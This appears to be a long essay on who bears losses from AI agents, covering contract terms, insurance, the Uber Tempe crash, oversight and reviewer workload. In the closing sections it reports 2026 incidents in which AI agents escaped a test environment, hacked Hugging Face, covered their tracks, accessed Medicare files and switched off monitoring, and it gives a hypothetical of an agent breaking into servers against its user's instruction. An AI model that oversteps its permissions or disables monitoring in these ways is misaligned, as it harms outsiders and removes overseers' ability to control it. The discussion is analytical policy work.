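Businesses are also writing terms to cover customers' AI agents. Street (2026), in *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent*, reports that the American retailer Target now treats whatever an approved shopping agent buys as the customer's own purchase. Target doesn't promise that the agent will do what the customer intended, and expects customers to review what it does. Walmart and Etsy had no such clause in May 2026. ConductAtlas reproduces a passage from Instacart's terms that covers AI agents a customer enables in the same clause as spouses and dependents who use the account.

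Target's position is easier to defend than it sounds, because the company didn't choose the agent, can't see the customer's instructions and can't tell a mistaken order from a change of mind. A spokesperson said customers could still return or exchange these purchases, so someone whose agent orders the wrong lamp probably loses only some time. The clause is harsher when a return can't repair the loss, for example if an agent sends a present to the wrong address along with the sender's name.

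The customer can be left with the whole loss from an agent's order, because Target's contract makes her responsible for the order and the agent provider's contract disclaims responsibility for it. Each company has a reasonable argument for its own clause, but the customer is probably the least able to prevent the loss.

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a November article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, criticises one of the biggest builders of AI for making its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes in updated "Commercial Terms". The description fits Meta, whose new terms put the responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers and were due to take effect on 30 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Anthropic's agreement has a similar name, but in its clause on outputs Anthropic asks customers to evaluate them and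 doesn't use the phrase "solely responsible".

Meta's terms cover any business with a Facebook page, an advertising account or a WhatsApp Business number. Nobody signs them, and a business that disagrees has to stop using Meta's products commercially. A shop that takes most of its orders through WhatsApp can hardly do that over a clause about AI. Businesses can opt out only of arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a court.

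### Are the terms fair?

Providers justify limits on their liability by arguing that customers choose how to use an agent. OpenAI says in its terms that users decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets. The retailer, for example, connected its agent to a database of strangers' addresses that the supplier may not know exists. Providers also argue that their prices assume limited liability. Anthropic tells consumers that it would not offer its services without these limits, and tells businesses that the limits are an essential part of the bargain.

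The retailer's figures show roughly what the limits are worth. Covering the retailer's expected database loss in full would cost the supplier $10,000 a year. If the supplier passed this on, the fee would rise by about 17%, from $60,000 to $70,000, which many customers would probably pay.

The supplier's bigger worry is that many customers could suffer the same failure at once, a risk that an average doesn't show. If one faulty update made the agents of 1,000 similar retailers delete their databases, the claims would come to $2 billion. This risk is the best argument for some kind of cap, but it doesn't justify one as low as a year's fees. A supplier could instead offer each customer a higher cap and limit its total liability for any single fault.

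Customers reply that they can't inspect what they are buying. They don't see how the developer trained the model or where its tests failed, and Anthropic forbids its business customers to reverse engineer the service. They can test an agent before using it, but as with staged release, a month of tests gives little evidence about rare mistakes. Anthropic's consumer terms tell users to confirm an agent's actions independently before relying on them. Spending 30 seconds checking each of the retailer's agent's 730,000 yearly actions would take about 6,100 hours, or roughly three full-time employees, so the agent would save very little work.

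Customers also say they can't bargain. This is true of most small firms, although Clifford Chance's remark about heavy negotiation suggests that large ones can. Publicity sometimes helps those that can't. OpenAI published terms for its new ChatGPT Business Hub on 10 November 2026, and lawyers thought the terms could make businesses give up claims against the company from before they signed up. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI changed the wording on 18 November, hours after the outlet first contacted it. OpenAI said it hadn't meant the terms to cover that situation. The change preserved publishers' copyright claims, which had nothing to do with agents, but businesses still give up claims arising from the customer-service agents they run in ChatGPT.

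The providers' case is much stronger for losses that come from a customer's own choices, such as giving an agent a login that can change every order, than for faults in the model itself, which the customer cannot see or repair. Most terms treat the two alike. The retailer could ask for a higher cap on losses from model faults, perhaps five years' fees, or $300,000. If the supplier refuses, the retailer at least knows it needs insurance or narrower permissions for the agent. Legislators could also void such clauses, as some American senators have proposed.

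### What insurers will cover

A general liability policy pays when a business has to compensate other people for injury, damaged property and certain other harms, such as defamation. Older policies rarely mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for harm caused by an AI agent even though the premium didn't account for that risk. Insurers have started to prevent this.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any actual or alleged use of AI, including in products that merely incorporate it. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add from January 2026.

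Insurers are permitted to use an exclusion, but we can't infer from this how many businesses have one in their policies. For those that do, the wording matters a great deal. Read literally, an exclusion for any alleged use of AI could leave a business uninsured against a claim over a faulty heater because an AI system wrote part of the instructions. A narrower exclusion might apply only to what a system generates, such as a false statement about a competitor, and leave other accidents covered.

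Other insurers see a business opportunity in AI failures, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to cover them through Armilla, a Canadian start-up. The policy can pay legal costs and damages when a customer or an outsider sues over an AI tool's mistakes, but only if the tool has performed worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. A chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% might qualify. The retailer's agent gets one action in 500 wrong. If its error rate is still one in 500 when it deletes the database, it hasn't got worse, and the insurer could refuse to pay.

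The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up founded in 2025, links its insurance to an audit of the agent against the company's own safety standard. This condition could make agents safer if the audit is thorough, but it could also give the insurer a reason not to pay if the deployer later changes the agent's permissions or stops using its approval step.

To settle these questions, the retailer should not only read its policy but also describe a particular accident to the insurer in writing, such as the agent deleting the order database with a valid login, and ask whether the policy would pay, up to what amount and on what conditions. A cyber policy may cover attacks by outsiders but not this accident, because nobody broke in.

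### Who pays the $2 million

Suppose the agent deletes the order database, and courts decide that the retailer owes customers and other claimants the whole $2 million. None of the claimants can show that the supplier is directly liable. The retailer's insurance excludes losses caused by AI. The retailer claims successfully against its supplier and puts everything it owns towards the debt.

| Who pays | Amount |
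|---|---|
| Supplier, up to its cap of twelve months' fees | $60,000 |
| Insurer | $0 |
| Retailer, from all its assets | $1,500,000 |
| Nobody | $440,000 |
| Total owed | $2,000,000 |

The claimants receive 78 cents for each dollar they are owed, and the retailer closes. Even this is optimistic, because the retailer may also owe money to a bank, its landlord, the tax authority and its staff. They would compete for the same $1.5 million, and some would probably be paid before the claimants. The supplier might also argue that the loss of a database is an excluded loss. If that argument succeeded, the supplier would not pay the $60,000, and $500,000 would be left unpaid. If the agent was a trial version with a cap of $1,000, the shortfall would be $499,000.

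If an insurance policy paid $500,000, the claimants would be paid in full. The supplier would still pay $60,000, and the retailer would pay $1.44 million. That would leave the retailer with only $60,000, so its owners might want a much larger policy than the claimants need.

### Too poor to be careful

A person or company that can't pay for all the harm it may cause has too little reason to prevent it, because any loss beyond its assets falls on someone else. It may also take on risky work that it would avoid if it had to pay in full. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

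The retailer's separate backup, which recovers 90% of a database loss, is worth up to $9,000 a year to everyone taken together. It is worth less to the retailer alone, because the retailer can't lose more than $1.5 million. Leaving aside the supplier's small contribution, the backup cuts the retailer's own expected loss from $7,500 a year to $1,000, a saving of $6,500. If the backup costs $8,000 a year, a retailer that considers only its own money won't buy it, although the backup prevents more harm than it costs.

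The problem is worse for smaller firms. A $2 million loss would bankrupt a firm with $100,000 in assets and the same agent. The backup would cut the loss to $200,000, which would still bankrupt the firm, so it would prevent $1.8 million of harm in a disaster but save the firm nothing. The firm would gain a little from a precaution that made the disaster less likely, but far less than its customers would.

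Such firms may not buy insurance voluntarily, for the same reason. Full cover for the database would cost the retailer at least $10,000 a year, while its own expected loss is $7,500. The extra $2,500 would protect only the claimants. Many owners would still buy some cover to avoid losing the business, and many would take more care than the calculation implies to protect their reputation or their customers.

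A liability cap can make a rich supplier treat a risk much as a poor one would. If nobody but the retailer can claim against it, the supplier has a 0.5% chance each year of paying $60,000 for a lost database, which averages $300 a year. Across 1,000 such customers, the total expected loss is $10 million a year and the supplier's share is $300,000. A repair that halved the risk would prevent $5 million of loss a year but save the supplier only $150,000 in claims. If the repair cost $2 million a year, the supplier would pay for it only if it also feared losing customers or being sued by outsiders.

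### Compulsory insurance or minimum capital

Governments could require deployers to buy insurance before using an agent for risky work, as drivers must in many countries. The claimants would then receive money up to the required limit even if the deployer had none. The premium could also restore the deployer's reason to take care. If having the separate backup cut the retailer's premium by about $9,000 a year, the retailer would buy the backup for $8,000.

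That works only if the insurer can tell a working backup from a broken one. Otherwise it will charge both retailers the same, and a fully insured retailer will save nothing by taking care. That retailer could then be less careful than it was when it had $1.5 million of its own at stake. Insurers can reduce the problem by making the retailer pay part of each loss and by inspecting its permissions, approval steps and backups.

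Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers are willing to sell it. If most of them exclude AI, a legal duty to insure effectively stops firms that can't find a policy from deploying AI at all. A policy with the wrong exclusions meets the legal requirement but pays no one. A sensible law would therefore set a minimum scope of cover and require the insurer to pay outsiders even when the deployer has broken a condition of the policy. The insurer could then recover the money from the deployer.

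A minimum capital requirement is simpler. A law could let a company use an agent with access to important records only if the company keeps, say, $2 million in assets to pay claims. A retailer with that much at stake would expect to bear the whole $10,000 a year and would gain the full $9,000 from the backup. The law wouldn't depend on insurers, and nobody would have to inspect the backup.

But the retailer would have to find another $500,000. At 5% a year, tying up that money would cost it $25,000, compared with a premium of perhaps $15,000 to cover the expected $10,000 loss and the insurer's costs and profit. The firm with $100,000 would need another $1.9 million and would probably have to stop using the agent, even if it was more careful than its larger competitors. The regulator would also have to check that the money was still there, because owners can take it out or promise it to a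 bank.

For deployers, compulsory insurance looks like the better remedy where insurers can inspect the agent and are willing to cover it, because it lets small, careful firms stay in business. Minimum capital suits the large suppliers better, since they can afford it and their faults can affect thousands of customers at once, but it would do little about losses they have capped by contract. A regulator could also let deployers choose between buying cover and reducing the possible loss to an amount they can pay. With the backup, the retailer's worst case falls from $2 million to $200,000, which it can pay from its own assets.

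## Choosing a person who answers for the system and can stop it

Insurance and capital requirements help pay for an accident, but a deployer also needs someone who can prevent one. Companies often give this job to a person who watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. Uber had such a person in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The woman in the driver's seat was the only person prosecutors charged.

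### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, as a Volvo controlled by Uber's software approached at 44 mph. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software also ignored her earlier movements, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still.

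The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, Uber had programmed a one-second pause in which the software held off braking and the safety driver could take over. The car gave her no signal that the pause had begun. When the pause ended, braking within the limits Uber had set could not prevent the collision, and in that situation the car was designed only to sound a warning and slow down gradually. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

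Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes couldn't prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. After the crash, the two companies got both systems to work together, so they could have solved the conflict earlier.

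That left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who could take control immediately by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. But she had spent 34% of the car's moving time on public roads looking down, and six seconds before the impact she looked down again for five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact. What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the authorities say she was streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another.

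Uber had made a lapse more likely. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both tasks to one driver, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

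The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The list also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

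Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days of the crash, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, and the family's lawyer didn't disclose the terms. Uber also closed its test programme in Arizona, according to Meyer (2019). A year after the crash, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", in a letter quoted by WAMC (2019). In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Vasquez's lawyer replied that Uber shared the blame because it had stopped putting a second employee in the car, which made a crash only a matter of time.

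### The moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when a system they could barely control fails. Blaming the nearest human preserves confidence in the technology, so this crumple zone protects the system instead of the person. An Observer column on the blog Memex puts Vasquez in the same position as the control-room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots in an Air France crash.

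Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had a working stop control, she broke a rule meant for this very situation, and according to the NTSB she would probably have had time to act if she had been watching. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when such a car endangers others. Nobody could have responded to a warning given 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber was therefore relying on Vasquez to watch the road continuously, which is much harder than responding to an alarm.

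Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe. A company with that many people watching a machine that usually works can be almost certain that some will look away, even if it can't predict who or when. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It could have taken these steps before anyone died. Vasquez may have deserved blame for the lapse, but Uber had far more control over how often lapses happened and how much damage they did.

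### The responsibility gap

In a moral crumple zone, people blame the wrong person, or blame one of several responsible people too heavily. In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines there is no right person to blame. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does because they could predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Blaming either would be unfair, and Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. He thought society had to choose between living with the gap and giving up such machines.

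Alice's booking agent, for example, broke into a cloud provider's servers while she slept, even though she had told it to consult her first. Its seller may have tested it carefully. If both Alice and the seller did everything we could reasonably ask, neither seems to deserve blame for the break-in.

Some writers reply that designers and deployers can close the gap. The best-known version of this reply calls for "meaningful human control". The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical account. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain its two conditions in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant people's reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. Under "tracing", at least one person who designs or operates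 the system must understand what it can do and be suitably placed to take moral responsibility for it. On this view, a company that can't find such a person shouldn't deploy the system, and if a gap opens anyway, the company has caused it.

Other philosophers think the gap matters less than Matthias supposed. Peter Königs asked in 2022 what exactly the problem with such gaps is. People have always suffered accidents that were nobody's fault, such as lightning strikes, and insurance can still compensate them. This argument is persuasive about blame, but an unpredictable agent differs from lightning because a company chooses to deploy it and profits from it. If unpredictability excused the company, it would benefit from knowing less about its agent.

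A different reply is that the debate treats several problems as one. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame for a harm. The people involved may be unable to explain to others, or to themselves, why it happened. A public body may be unable to account to citizens for what its systems do. People may not know their duties to prevent harm, or may lack the means or motivation to carry them out.

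Separating blame from preventive duties helps in understanding the Tempe crash. Prosecutors found someone to blame, so the gap in blame was formally closed. The failure to assign preventive duties was worse. Uber's test division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks, and it left those duties to its head of operations. Convicting Vasquez five years later did not correct that failure. A deployer can assign these duties without first settling whether Matthias was right about blame, and it will do more good by starting with them. Baum and colleagues endorse a similar shift, from finding someone to blame towards building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

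### What the word "autonomous" hides

Matthias's argument depends on how independent the machine is, and companies have some influence over how independent it seems. An article on AIhub points out that "autonomous" has two incompatible meanings. Engineers use it for a system that operates without constant human direction. Kantian moral philosophers use it for a being that acts on principles it has thought about and endorsed, which no current AI system does. If a company blames a failure on its system's "autonomous nature", people may take the word in the philosophers' sense and overlook the human decisions behind the system's training, permissions and deployment. One researcher whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed called the idea of an autonomous, conscious system "really harmful" because it distracts from the harm real people suffer.

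The Tempe car was autonomous in the engineers' sense, since nobody was steering. But people had decided that the software would pause for a second, that Volvo's automatic braking would be off and that the driver would be alone, and each of these decisions can be attributed to a person or at least a department.

Calling an AI system autonomous can be legitimate. Investigators need to know whether a person or a program was in control at a given moment, and a deployer that honestly says its agent acts without supervision is warning people. The description becomes an evasion when a company offers it instead of explaining what happened. California has barred the legal defence that the AI acted autonomously, but a company can still give that excuse to customers and journalists.

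### What makes an appointment fair

An appointment is fair if the person could have prevented the kind of harm they answer for with the information, time and powers that come with the job. Vasquez had the power to intervene, but Uber gave her no useful warning and little help with staying alert. The retailer's operations manager is listed in the register beside the order database, but her appointment is even less fair because she can neither see what the agent does there nor stop it.

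Hu and Rong say that anyone who answers for an agent needs meaningful control over it, should be liable in proportion to that control, and must be able to terminate it. The ability to terminate it is the easiest of these to check. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* adds that something outside the model should enforce the shutdown, so that the agent can't bypass it. Control also has to affect the result. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic tool. The system must let her change the conclusion, and must then act on the changed version.

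Proportionate liability would have shifted much of the burden in Tempe from Vasquez to Uber. It is harder to apply when an AI agent does something nobody could have prevented, because everyone's share of control is then small and the shares may not add up to the whole loss. The rule is therefore better for dividing responsibility within a company than for deciding how much a victim receives. The retailer should pay the customer in full, then consider how much its reviewer could have done to prevent the loss.

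The main disagreement is about what counts as meaningful control. Hu and Rong object that the human who bears the loss usually couldn't have stepped in fast enough. If control requires being able to step in that fast, nobody can properly answer for an agent that works overnight, and people must either watch every step or not use the agent. Baum and colleagues argue that limits fixed in advance can also be meaningful control. They describe a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well not have an agent, but checking only monthly totals would reveal problems too late.

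Their solution is a "normative agenda", a written account of what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the decision to a person. The agent works within the agenda, and the leader then inspects the record and revises the agenda. One of their examples shows why she has to look at patterns as well as single decisions. The agent declines each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a full diary, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of requests from her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would reject this pattern as soon as she saw it.

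Baum and colleagues argue that if something goes wrong despite a careful agenda, she must answer for it to the people affected, even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability". It is less than blame, and it doesn't determine who pays.

Fixing a limit in advance may not be enough, since Alice's agent ignored hers. Baum and colleagues partly anticipate this objection when they say that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it. They count both training the model and technical barriers inside and outside it as such mechanisms. For irreversible actions, the barriers deserve more trust than training, because a limit that the payment company enforces holds even while the head of customer service is asleep.

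With that condition, Baum and colleagues have the better argument about agents that work quickly. Hu and Rong are still right that the person needs a way to stop the agent, because even good limits won't cover everything. For refunds, the retailer should appoint the head of customer service, who can set the limits, see the results and, once finance gives her access, disable the key. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), companies are also asked under Singapore's 2026 framework for agents to allocate responsibilities clearly both inside and outside the organisation. The retailer would need to agree with its supplier on who fixes a fault in the model and how quickly.

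### How much time a reviewer has

The retailer also has a reviewer, who works an eight-hour shift, or 28,800 seconds. How much she can do in that time depends on what the retailer asks her to check.

| What she checks | Actions a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 14.4 seconds |
| Irreversible actions, if they make up 10% | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| Irreversible actions, if they make up 0.8% | 16 | 30 minutes |

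If she takes no breaks, she has 14.4 seconds for each refund. That is enough time to see that the refund is below $100, but not also to open the order, read what the customer wrote and judge whether the refund is due. In 30 minutes she can do all of that and phone the customer.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) analyses the same problem in software teams, where agents write code and people approve it. It compares the rate at which decisions arrive with the rate at which a person can properly check them. If properly checking one of the retailer's actions takes five minutes, the reviewer can check 96 in an eight-hour shift. She could check 16 actions in 80 minutes, but 2,000 would take her about 21 shifts.

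Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds H by enough, the reviewer stops judging the work altogether and approves whatever has passed the automatic tests. Adding more tests gives her more passing results to rely on but no more time to judge the work. The record looks the same whether or not she understood the decision. They call the result a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it.

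This argument is conceptual, and they don't test it with an experiment or measure where the threshold lies. They say better tools can only move the threshold, which is true if the number of decisions keeps growing, but a deployer can stop that growth. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding staff. It also recommends letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions so that people can concentrate on the rest.

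Reviewing only 16 actions has its own problems. If the sorting software wrongly classes a message containing a home address as routine, the reviewer never sees it. About 11 of the 16 will arise while she is off shift, so those customers must wait. If one action in 500 is wrong, she will see a real mistake about once a month, and she could approve everything unread and still be right 99.8% of the time.

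Boredom of that kind helped cause the crash in Tempe, where Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known errors into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewer catches. If the retailer planted one a day, its reviewer would see about 30 planted errors for every real one, which would give her a good reason to keep reading. The retailer would have to make sure that any planted refund she misses is never paid out.

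Nobody reviews the other 1,984 actions one by one. Romanchuk and Bondar propose that someone take responsibility for whole batches of actions or for the system, rather than for each action. At the retailer, that would be the head of customer service, who chose the limits and can look for patterns at the end of the week.

### Experiments on delegation, approval and blame

Fixing limits in advance puts a lot of trust in whoever writes the instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested what people do with that power in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). In their main task, participants were paid more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% chose full honesty when they set a machine a general goal on a range from accuracy to profit.

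Participants never had to tell the machine to lie. Requests for cheating also rose when they could teach it by choosing the examples it learned from. A preprint of the study, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that these effects held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

Köbis and colleagues then had participants write instructions in ordinary language for language models or other people to carry out. Participants didn't always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But the machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it.

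The game was artificial and its stakes were small, and a manager with a reputation to protect may behave better. Still, the retailer could easily recreate the conditions. If the head of customer service tells the agent to cut refunds by 10%, it might start refusing refunds to customers who are entitled to them, and she could sincerely say that she never asked for that. A human team might have objected. The person who answers for the agent should answer for its targets as well as its rules, and write down which ways of reaching a target are off limits.

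Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also looked at people using its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is close to what Baum and colleagues recommend. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time. Most of these users were supervising their own work, so they had more reason to pay attention than a clerk who approves refunds for strangers.

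Experiments on blame suggest that an overseer who disagrees with a machine takes a personal risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to imagine judging a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI tool had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% when the tool had missed it too. When participants learned how often the tool raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the first case fell from 73% to about half.

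The participants read a short description and decided alone, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. But if real juries reason the same way, a cautious radiologist will learn to agree with the tool, and the hospital will lose the independent opinion it pays for. The retailer's reviewer may do the same if she expects more trouble for wrongly overruling the agent than for approving its mistake. Her employer can make this less likely by telling her, and anyone who later judges her work, how often the agent is wrong.

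### Signs of a nominal overseer

An auditor can usually tell, before anything goes wrong, whether a reviewer can do the job. The examples in the table are invented.

| Sign | What an auditor might find at the retailer |
|---|---|
| No time | The reviewer approves 2,000 actions in a shift |
| No information | She sees the amount of a refund but not the customer's messages |
| No power to refuse | The software pays the refund after ten minutes if she hasn't answered |
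| Penalties for delay | Her bonus depends on how fast she clears the queue |

Most of these leave traces in the software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists several measures, including how long a reviewer spends on each approval, how long cases wait in the queue, and how often she overrules the agent or passes a case to someone else. A reviewer who checks 16 actions a day should find only about one real mistake a month, so two weeks without overruling the agent means little. If she goes a year without overruling it, or misses most of the planted errors, she is probably approving actions without reading them.

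Penalties for delay are harder to find, because they may exist only in a bonus scheme or in how a manager reacts. The auditor could ask the reviewer, without her manager in the room, about the last time she held something up and what happened to her afterwards. If she was told off, the retailer should change the target or stop counting her approval as a safeguard. Until it does, whoever set the target should answer for what she lets through.

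## Getting repair to outsiders who never agreed to the risk

The retailer's reviewer checks refunds, so she protects the retailer and its customers. No reviewer protects the woman whose address the agent gave to her former partner. She isn't a customer, and her details are in the order database only because a friend sent her a present. The law may entitle her to compensation, but she can't claim it until she finds out what happened.

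### Why outsiders are worst placed

Moffatt knew which airline had misled him and could quote the chatbot's answer, but the woman has no such evidence. When her former partner turns up at her door, she may suspect the friend or a neighbour before she thinks of the retailer's software. Even if she guesses that the retailer gave out her address, she can't tell whether an employee or an AI agent did it, because the record of the conversation is in the retailer's logs.

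The outsider also never agreed to any terms. This helps her in court, because the supplier's liability cap doesn't bind her, but she lacks the small advantages of being a customer. She has no account to log in to and no order number to give the help desk. She can't threaten to shop elsewhere, so the retailer has less commercial reason to treat her well. She bears the most serious of the risks the agent brings and gets nothing in return, whereas customers at least get quick answers at night.

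### The steps of repair

Somebody first has to detect the disclosure. The retailer could have a program search the agent's replies every night for addresses that don't belong to the customer in the conversation. Staff must then link the reply to the agent, the login it used and the company responsible for the agent.

Next, the retailer has to tell the woman. It may have her address but no phone number or email, so it might have to send a courier or ask the friend to pass on a warning. A quick warning could matter more to her than any later payment, because even a day's notice would let her stay somewhere else.

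The retailer must also preserve the records by stopping any automatic deletion of logs as soon as it suspects a leak. It should then restore what it can and pay for the rest, such as her move.

The company that caused the harm controls most of the process of getting repair to outsiders. It holds the logs and knows whose data the agent disclosed, so outsiders depend on it to volunteer that information, even though they may then sue it.

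### Two intrusions from 2026

The speed of repair differed widely after two intrusions by OpenAI's agents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, according to reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, summarised in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

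Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an AI agent but didn't say which one, as Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face* reports. Around 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, and it announced this on 21 July.

The other intrusion happened earlier but took much longer to become known. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

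| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' first access | 11 July | 18 June |
| The victim knew of an intrusion | By 16 July | By 10 September |
| The victim knew of OpenAI's role | By 21 July | By 10 September |
| Days from first access to that point | 10 | 84 |

Scale probably explains much of the difference. Hundreds of agents attacking a company for more than two days are hard to miss, while one agent opening files may look like an ordinary visitor. The victim of a quiet intrusion may therefore find out only if the company whose agent was responsible tells them.

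A delay of 84 days can also destroy evidence. If the portal kept detailed logs for only 30 days, as long as the retailer keeps its backups, the entries for 18 June would have expired in mid-July. And if any of the files concerned patients, those patients couldn't watch for misuse of their details during the delay.

The dates don't show when OpenAI learned of the access. After the Hugging Face attack, it began a broader review of what its models had been doing, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). If the review uncovered the Medicare access, most of the delay came from poor detection, which better monitoring would fix. But if OpenAI had known since June, it failed to tell the victim, and better monitoring wouldn't fix that.

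In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that can do this may leave no record for an outsider to request. OpenAI should therefore keep its logs where its agents can't reach them, and deployers should do the same with their backups.

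Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions by their own AI systems. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. That makes OpenAI look less exceptional, but it also means more outsiders are exposed.

### Who bore the costs

According to a lawsuit described by The Pulse of NH, the agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face would have had to remove the files, replace the credentials and work out what the agents had seen. None of the news reports on the lawsuits gives a cost for this work or mentions a payment from OpenAI. Australian officials had to find out what the agent had opened on the Medicare portal, and taxpayers presumably paid for their time.

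OpenAI bore costs too. It paid for investigations and stronger safeguards, paused the training of its most capable models and held back the release of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. These measures may have cost OpenAI more than the attack cost Hugging Face, and they give it a good reason to prevent another intrusion. But they did not reimburse the victims for their repairs.

### Suing on someone else's behalf

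Hugging Face has the most obvious claim against OpenAI, but it indicated that it wouldn't sue, according to Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). Whitmer told POLITICO that he then decided it was important that "somebody do it". Companies have ordinary reasons to avoid such a case, including its cost and the risk of revealing their own security weaknesses. Nvidia had also announced in September that it would buy Hugging Face.

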